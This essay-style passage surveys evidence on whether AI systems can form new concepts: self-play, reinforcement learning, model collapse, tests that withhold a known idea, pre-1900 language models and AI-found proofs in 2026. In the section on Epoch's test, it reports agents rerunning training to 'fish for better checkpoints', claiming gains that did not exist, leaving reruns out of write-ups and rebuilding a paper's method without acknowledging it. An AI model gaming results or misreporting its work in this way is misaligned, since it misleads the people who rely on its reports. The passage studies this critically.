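Other work extends the method to agents. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Agent0, in which one agent sets tasks for another that uses tools. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has a model plant bugs in real software and repair them, and reports better results throughout training than with human-made data. *SWE-growth* (November 2026) also trains on planted bugs, but only those that pass a set of checks when the code runs.

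These loops tend to stall, and the survey describes collapse as the default when either the selection of training data or the link between reward and reality fails. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one cause is that a model rewarded for setting difficult problems can make them difficult in useless ways. In the paper's experiments with Lean, the problem-setter drifted towards long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". Lean could check the proofs, but proving such statements taught the solver little.

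Bailey and colleagues changed two things. They showed the problem-setter a target problem that the solver had not yet solved and asked for a simpler, related one. They also had a fixed copy of the model, the "Guide", score each new problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four tries at each. The researchers projected that in the long run the smaller model would solve 7% more problems than the same model trained only on the targets.

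The Guide was probably not the main reason. Without it, the projected solve rate fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. When they also removed the target problems, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The targets came mostly from a collection of human mathematics problems, so people still decided what was worth learning. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from a coding experiment that each round must add information the model can learn. One of their remedies is to bring in new material from outside.

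### What reinforcement learning adds

A model can score higher because it has gained an ability or because it has become more reliable at something it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the improvement is mostly in reliability. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ tries succeeded. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries before the training than after it.

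A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Average score, 1 try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model has become much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it no longer solves problem B at all. To check whether the original models were just guessing lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on 25 school-level problems that the original model rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. By contrast, distillation, which here meant training on a stronger model's written solutions, improved results at every number of tries.

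Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck. A popular method called GRPO makes a group of tries at each problem and compares the reward $r_i$ for each try with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes tries with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every try fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

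Cai and colleagues used a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. The share of test problems the model solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas may well have come from the teacher, so this is weak evidence that a model can exceed its old limits on its own.

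Another reply is that the training runs were too short or made too few attempts at each problem. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) summarizes two relevant studies. ProRL kept improving over thousands of training steps, and BroRL made more attempts at each problem, which raises the chance of finding a rare success.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. It learned rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so it could reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers then gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within 256 tokens, and rewarded it only for the right final letter.

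After thousands of training steps, the model began to turn "bae" into "a" in one move, and it reused many such shortcuts in later problems. The trained model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 tries, whereas the original model had solved none of the 32 test problems at those levels in 1,024 tries each. In a similar experiment, Qwen3-4B learned shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never shown or required.

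These shortcuts resemble DreamCoder's "map", except that the model stores them in its weights. The token limit makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because the original model might have solved some of the problems with a higher limit. The shortcuts also depended on earlier training, and hardly appeared when that training included as many shortening steps but fewer of them in a row.

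In the same experiment, when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model only to copy attempts that passed the check, it improved quickly and then levelled off. One weakness of this method is that an attempt can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, which the model then learns to copy. GRPO also trains on the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in those than in successful ones.

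Later in 2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found support for both sides. A small model learned to solve 29 problems it had previously got wrong on its usual single try, but the original version could solve all 29 within 64 tries. In another run, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when formatting errors were forgiven. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to reason forwards from what was given, backwards from the goal, or both ways. Reinforcement learning improved the strategies a model had been taught, but did not produce one it had not been taught.

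These results suggest that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into procedures that a model almost never produced before. None of the results shows a model acquiring a procedure whose parts it lacked. The experiments used small models and far less training than the leading AI companies can afford, so we can't infer from them how far this kind of combination can go.

### Training without a check

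In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the unfiltered output of earlier models. Over several generations, the models lost the rarer parts of the original data and their output deteriorated, an effect now called model collapse.

Random sampling partly explains how rare ideas disappear when models train on text from earlier models. If one text in 100 contains a certain idea, a random sample of 100 texts misses it 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A model trained only on such a sample may never produce the idea, and then later models trained only on its output can't learn it. This puts new concepts at risk because they start out rare.

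*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. It also notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. Many early warnings were based on the assumption that each model generation's output replaced the human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding the new output to the original data can prevent collapse.

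In experiments with medical data, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that models trained on a larger share of real data preserved more of the original variety. Filtering out poor synthetic samples also helped, and a filtered mix with 25% real data could do about as well as unfiltered mixes with more real data.

Self-generated data can be an advantage if it is filtered well. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the synthetic examples that passed a check were better training material than the full human-written set. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows mathematically that the benefit depends on the amount of data and on the filter's strictness and bias. A filter that rejects anything that looks unfamiliar would remove new ideas,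 just as training without a filter would.

### Where no quick check exists

A model that is right 2% of the time usually can't identify which 2% of its answers are correct. The check identifies them, so the model can learn from its best attempts instead of its average ones. The model still has to come up with the ideas. Even Lean, which has confirmed AI-written proofs of theorems that no person had proved, doesn't distinguish good ideas from useless ones.

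Many fields have no equivalent of Lean, and developers use another language model as the judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out that the judge's competence then limits the reward. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they judge their own solutions imperfectly. They may be right, but their system had Lean to catch false proofs. These successes all relied on a game's rules, a program or a proof checker, so they don't test Byrnes's claim that language models can't get useful new concepts into their own weights without outside help.

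Real-world results can also serve as the check, as Silver and Sutton propose, but they often come slowly. Bailey and colleagues' small model overtook the large one after 6.3 million attempts. If each attempt had required a month of observation in a hospital ward, one ward would have needed 525,000 years. A system in such a field has to learn from far fewer tests, so its choice of tests matters much more.

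Even a reliable test can reward the wrong concept. Semmelweis's theory and germ theory both predict that handwashing saves lives, so a training loop that rewarded only lower death rates in his ward would not have favored germ theory. To tell them apart, someone had to think of a case where they disagree, such as whether a midwife who has never been near a corpse could spread the disease.

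## Tests that withhold a known idea and ask models to find it

To find out whether a model could have thought of germ theory, an experimenter would need a model that had never read about germs. The experimenter could describe a maternity ward where patients were dying and ask the model for the cause. Several groups have run tests like this with other ideas. They pick a known idea, try to make sure the model has not seen it, and give the model the problem that the idea solved. They can score the model's attempt because they already know the answer.

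If the idea is a technical method, the score can be a single number. Let $S_0$ be the result of a good existing method, $S_h$ the result of the method that people found and $S_m$ the result of the model's own method. The share of the human gain that the model recovered is

$$g = \frac{S_m - S_0}{S_h - S_0}$$

If the existing method scores 50, the human method scores 70 and the model's method scores 53, then $g$ is 15%. A model can do well on this measure with an idea different from the human one, as long as the idea works.

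### A training method from January 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The withheld idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training language models published that January. The original paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), explains that the usual kind of reinforcement learning gets only one number from each attempt at a problem. Attempts often provide more information, such as an error message that may explain why a program crashed.

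SDPO puts this feedback in the model's context window and has the model predict its own attempt again, token by token. It then trains the model without the feedback to predict more like the model with it, by reducing

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the attempt and $f$ is the feedback. A step that looks like a mistake to a model that has read the error message becomes less likely next time. This is essentially context distillation, with feedback in place of a document. Researchers already had context distillation and reinforcement learning, so SDPO is closer to a combination of known ideas than to something like germ theory.

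Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. They had to come up with a new training method, program it, test it and keep improving it until they succeeded or gave up.

On a generous reading, Sol's method recovered 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the improvement that came from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

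Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. An agent that learned from its own write-ups would have stored these lucky scores as discoveries.

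GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch also tried giving Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the score in the original paper.

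Astra, which had read the paper, did better than Sol, which had run 3,000 hours of experiments. This is weak evidence that agents still depend on human-written data for new ideas, because Astra is a newer and more capable model that had probably read a lot of other recent research, so it might have beaten Sol without the paper. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is a cleaner test because the model is the same. Even the models that knew about SDPO fell short, so Sol and Fable 5 may have been held back partly by difficulty in carrying out an idea, rather than in having one.

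Epoch also did not give people the same task. We know about the team that developed SDPO because it succeeded, and most attempts to invent a better training method probably fail. If only one skilled team in 20 would find something as good as SDPO with this budget, two models that were each as good as a typical team would both fail about 90% of the time. The results do show that these models can't reliably produce a method as good as SDPO on request, but perhaps most researchers can't either.

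### Questions from two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers were not yet public. They took the central question of each paper that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent write its own paper on it. The teams, which had worked on these questions for months, graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

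One question was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of prediction model. The teams wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and access to the open web.

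The authors rejected both papers. The one on personas got 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector got 1, the lowest possible. David Africa, a co-author of the original personas paper, called the agent's experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Both teams said that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own. The agents also did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but they went wrong when their hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the detector project, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests on data it had partly made up. It spent the remaining time, about 110 hours, on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind would work, which Viet Nguyen, from the original team, called "a huge leap".

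In the personas project, the agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It stopped exploring after five hours because the first method had given some encouraging results. The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

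These results weaken the hope that agents will form new concepts by themselves, since a concept like the germ usually comes after the obvious explanations have failed. But the test does not measure that ability alone. An agent that misjudges how much it can do in a day, or how much evidence a claim needs, will write a poor paper even if it could have had the right idea. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not simply report finding nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

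There were only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already settled on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. I would expect this to matter more if the papers had been borderline. Most of the same problems appeared when the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software.

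They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic has deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit might also explain part of Fable 5's poor result in Epoch's test.

### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Telling a current model to forget what came later does not reliably remove that knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers therefore have to train a model from scratch on old text, and several have done so.

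The largest such model described in *Introducing talkie* is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. AI Paper Delta's *History LLMs* describes a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text up to 1913.

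The project closest to Hassabis's question is Michael Hla's GPT-1900. Hla first trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. He then trained it on physics texts and used reinforcement learning on contradictions in the physics of the time. When Hla described some experiments that had puzzled physicists, the model sometimes wrote that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla still considered it too small for real reasoning.

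These answers are intriguing, but the prompts contained a large hint. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of experimental results to consider, and few knew which would overturn their theories. Someone who picks out the right experiments and says they contradict the accepted view has already done part of the discovery.

The exact cutoff also matters a great deal. One version of the model, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Max Planck had already proposed, in December 1900, that energy comes in definite amounts. Hendrik Lorentz had also published essentially the equations of special relativity, which relate the position $x$ and time $t$ of an event to the values $x'$ and $t'$ for someone moving at speed $v$:

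$$x' = \gamma\,(x - vt), \qquad t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{c^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light. Lorentz treated $t'$ as a mathematical aid. Einstein's new idea in 1905 was that $t'$ is the time a moving clock really shows, so two people in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happened at the same moment. A model that wrote down the equations might only be repeating Lorentz, so a better test would be to ask it what time a moving clock shows.

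Later text also gets into the training data by accident. Talkie had learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt became president in 1933, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*. A library may give a book the wrong date, or a reprint may have a modern introduction. Modern AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers used older text-recognition software. Hla's standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a separate version built to avoid this.

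Even a little later text in the training data could give away the withheld idea. If 0.001% of GPT-1900's 22 billion tokens came from later books, that would be 220,000 tokens, or about two books, and one of them might explain relativity.

Developers can check a training cutoff by measuring how well a model predicts text from before and after it. TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), needs 1.24 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text, which means it predicts the later text less well. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which applies a similar test to a model of classical Chinese, found that models whose training text did not stop in 1840 also predicted accounts of later years less well. A higher figure for later text therefore doesn't prove that the cutoff worked, and an average over many documents would hardly change if two later books had slipped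 into the training text.

So far, failures in these experiments are also hard to interpret, because a model that fails to find relativity may not be good enough at physics. GPT-1900 can handle only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, and the problem, its reasoning and its answer must all fit within that limit. There is also far less digitized text from before 1900 than from today, so a historical model will usually be weaker than a current one even if its developers do everything right.

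### New concepts on request

In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-max turn existing technical concepts into new ones, starting with 150 from each of three fields (communications, electromagnetics and AI). The model either proposed a new concept outright or had to split the original into parts, change the most promising ones and put the result back together. This produced 32,400 concepts.

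Eight of the researchers rated a sample of 360 concepts from 1 to 5 for novelty and plausibility, with three raters per concept. They counted a concept as "creative synthesis" if it averaged at least 4 on both scales, and as "groundless fabrication" if it averaged at least 4 for novelty but less than 4 for plausibility. For example, a refrigerator lining that absorbs ethylene gas, which makes fruit ripen, would be a synthesis. A coating that makes the food's cells dormant with a "bioelectric field" would be a fabrication, because it combines real terms without a mechanism that connects them.

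| Rating | Concepts | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Novel and plausible | 17 | 4.7% |
| Novel but not plausible | 64 | 17.8% |
| Not very novel | 279 | 77.5% |

About one in five of the highly novel concepts was also plausible. Only six met a stricter plausibility threshold of 4.5. The raters belonged to the research team but did not know which model or method had produced each concept.

Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, on 20 concepts from papers published in 2024 or later. Each concept combined an idea from communications with one from AI. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 all 400 possible pairings of these communications and AI ideas. For 17 of the 20 original pairs, GPT-4o judged that the concept GPT-3.5 produced matched the published one.

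The model achieved its 85% success rate without having to decide which ideas to combine. There aren't many ways to merge "semantic communication" and "knowledge graph." GPT-4o also gave the concepts that matched nothing an average plausibility rating of 3.23 out of 4. If nearly every pair yields something that sounds reasonable, the hard part is finding the few worth pursuing, and the researchers had already done that by starting from published papers.

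Plausibility ratings are also a doubtful way to find those few, because raters judge an idea by what they already believe. In 1850, many doctors would have rated germ theory as novel but not plausible, grouping it with the groundless fabrications. They could have learned more by testing the theory, for example by boiling surgical instruments and checking whether fewer patients died.

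## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show about new concepts

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems that no person had solved. They can't have copied the solutions from their training data, which is always a risk in tests that withhold a known idea. But a solution to an old problem doesn't have to contain a new concept, because a system can also succeed by searching extensively with known methods or by applying an idea from one field to a problem in another. To find out which happened, someone has to understand the solution.

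### The view in August

In an August essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and a co-author wrote that they were impressed by AI's results in mathematics but had not yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. Mathematicians often make progress by identifying the objects central to a question and building a theory of them. The two thought AI systems were very good at recombining existing ideas but weak at building such theories, though they expected this to change "sooner rather than later".

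One example is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, every point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$ steps, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes the distance 1. Other numbers give even more neighbours. With the best choice for each $n$, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, but more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. Paul Erdős conjectured 80 years ago that no arrangement does essentially better.

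In May, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Schneier and his co-author think an expert in that field would probably have found the counterexample by looking for one. But most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture, and nobody with the right expertise had a reason to try to disprove it. The model contributed an unexpected link between two fields, although they already had some connection, since sums of squares belong to number theory.

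Finding the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one polynomial map can undo another, was closer to pure search. The counterexample was hard to find among a huge number of possibilities but quick to check.

Howlett reported on 12 August in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had also tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made significant progress on a related problem. Many people thought proving the hypothesis itself would require a deep new insight, so the attempt was a good test of whether AI could get further without new concepts.

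### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and the Euler equations describe an idealized fluid without friction. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in finite time, an event called blow-up. In early September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. At about the same time, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released AI-assisted proofs of blow-up for several fluid equations, including Euler's.

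The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained on social media that the Alpöge and Buckmaster proofs extend an approach developed by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple. The flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Even a ripple a million times weaker than the flow catches up after about 20 doublings. It then becomes the dominant flow, and the next ripple grows on top of it. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, because $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$.

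Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could already do something similar for related equations, but they had to push the fluid with an outside force that was not perfectly smooth. The September proofs worked with a smooth force. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu removed the force from the Euler result. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes by using a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proving that an exact solution exists close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes this approach as one of the expected paths to the result.

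In these cases, people had the main ideas first and AI helped take them further than anyone had before. People can also follow them fairly well. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, although he and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is harder to learn from. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen's finding that the solution's Lean proof does not match its written proof. A mathematician who reads the written proof to find the idea that Lean confirmed may therefore be studying a different argument.

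### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\psi(x)$ be the sum of $\log p$ over all powers of primes $p$ up to $x$. For $x = 10$, it counts $\log 2$ three times (for 2, 4 and 8), $\log 3$ twice, and $\log 5$ and $\log 7$ once, for a total of 7.8. The sum stays close to $x$, and a formula describes the difference:

$$\psi(x) = x - \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho} + \text{smaller terms}$$

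Each $\rho$ is a complex number where the Riemann zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which extends the sum $\sum n^{-s}$ to values of $s$ where it doesn't converge, equals zero. The sum over $\rho$ leaves out some well-understood zeros at negative numbers. A zero with real part $\beta$ makes $\psi(x)$ swing around $x$ by an amount that grows like $x^\beta$. The Riemann hypothesis is that $\beta = \frac12$ for every such zero. When $x$ is a trillion, $x^{1/2}$ is a million, while $x^{0.9}$ is about 63 billion.

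The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that every $\beta$ is below some fixed number less than 1. A proof of it was among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Within two weeks, Dunn and other experts had begun to analyse it.

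Most of the 377 results came from a single prompt, so people probably steered the models much less than in the work on fluids. But a list of successes doesn't show how often the models failed. Their success rate would be 94% if they had tried 400 problems, and less than 1% if they had tried 40,000. The proof is impressive either way, but anyone who wants to rely on such models for new ideas needs to know roughly how often they succeed.

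On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalization to a family of similar functions, that he had found with Claude. It came as a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest is to show that a certain combination of sums over primes, $G(x)$, satisfies

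$$G(x) \le x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$$

for every $x$ between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like and $Y$ can be arbitrarily large. The second step shows that a zero with real part above $\frac12$ would be incompatible with these bounds. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second step has ruled out, so every real part must be exactly $\frac12$.

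By Alpöge's account, the first step descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used around 1970 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there many times over, in the sense that $(x-2)^3$ is zero three times at $x = 2$. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros when we count the repeats. If it is zero $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

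$$N m \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero 50 times at each solution therefore leaves room for only 20 solutions.

The whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. The new proof imitates them with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to $x$, the chain has about $\sqrt{x}$ links. Alpöge had identified a simplified problem where a related trick worked, and the right setting for the analogy. Claude proposed the length of the chain. Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, says Claude was well ahead of him by the end. He had been preparing to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, and he and Claude worked together for months. We can't tell from this account how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner,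 or Alpöge without Claude.

Specialists' first impressions are that the proof draws heavily on existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. To Tao, it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connect number theory with symmetry. Zador, who is not a mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. In March, Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second now looks closer to the truth.

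So far, the autumn results fit Schneier and his co-author's description of what AI does. Three months after they called the summer's results relatively low-hanging fruit, AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems, apparently without building a new theory. A problem's difficulty is evidently a poor guide to whether it needs a new concept.

But nobody has yet understood the whole proof, so it may contain a new concept that people haven't noticed. The long chain of theta lifts is a plausible candidate. If mathematicians name the chain and use it on unrelated problems, then the August judgment was already out of date by November.

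### From 17 million lines to a short derivation

Alpöge's Lean code was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Mathematicians confirmed within a day that it proved the hypothesis. They roughly followed the questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out for such cases: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. None of these questions is about why the theorem is true. Alpöge had tried to produce a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

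Better versions of the proof appeared quickly. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. Luke Sernau rewrote the Lean code with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) built on all of this to give a short derivation.

| Version | Date | Length | Left unproved |
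|---|---|---|---|
| First Lean proof | 20 November | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| Working guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | 13 hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Shortened Lean proof | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | nothing |
| Short derivation | 2 December | a short paper | one arithmetic bound |

The complete versions of the proof are still in Lean, and the readable ones leave out the hardest part. People can now understand how the hypothesis follows from the main inequality, but they mostly have to trust the computer that the inequality is true.

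Sernau's version of the proof is more than 200 times shorter than the original, which may be a sign of new concepts. DreamCoder adds an operation to its library when naming a repeated pattern makes its programs shorter overall. If much of the reduction in the proof similarly came from naming arguments that the original repeated thousands of times, those arguments would be worth studying. But the original may just have contained a lot of needless code.

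People also write proofs that are dauntingly hard to read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes one from 1963 that ran to more than 250 pages and filled an issue of a journal. Students at the California Institute of Technology included it in a list they have been compiling for a 40-hour contest. They had planned to have teams solve open problems with AI, but after thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the students and some of their critics agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. Explanations of the Riemann proof also draw a large audience. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear about it.

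In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's code isn't a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "proof". The code still establishes that the hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can now rely on every theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". But De Toffoli and Duede's standard is a reasonable test of whether people have gained a concept, because they can't apply an idea to a new problem if nobody can say what it is.

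### Concepts as new moves in a search

We need a clearer definition of a concept to decide whether a proof contains a new one. Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. If a proof takes ten steps and each step has a hundred options, there are $100^{10}$ possible paths, far too many to try. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous, changes which options the solver tries first without changing the options themselves. If such a feeling narrowed the hundred options to three good ones at each step, only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths would remain.

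An explicit concept gives a solver a new move. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed. There are 62 squares left, and each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Someone could try arrangements for years without learning whether this is possible. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the task is impossible. A solver who only got better at choosing where to put the next domino would never discover this, because the proof requires counting colours.

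Asvin G. considers a concept good if it increases how much the solver learns for a given amount of effort. What the solver learns is a change in belief, and the usual way to measure this, called relative entropy, is

$$I = \sum_h q(h) \log_2 \frac{q(h)}{p(h)}$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability of each possibility before the step and $q(h)$ is the probability afterwards. A calculation that raises someone's confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95% gives them 0.71 bits.

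Suppose the domino player is at first 50% sure that the task is impossible, and that if a solution exists, each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. One failed attempt raises the player's confidence that the task is impossible to 50.025%, a gain of about 0.0000002 bits of information. Counting colours raises it from 50% to 100%, a gain of one bit, which is more than five million times as much.

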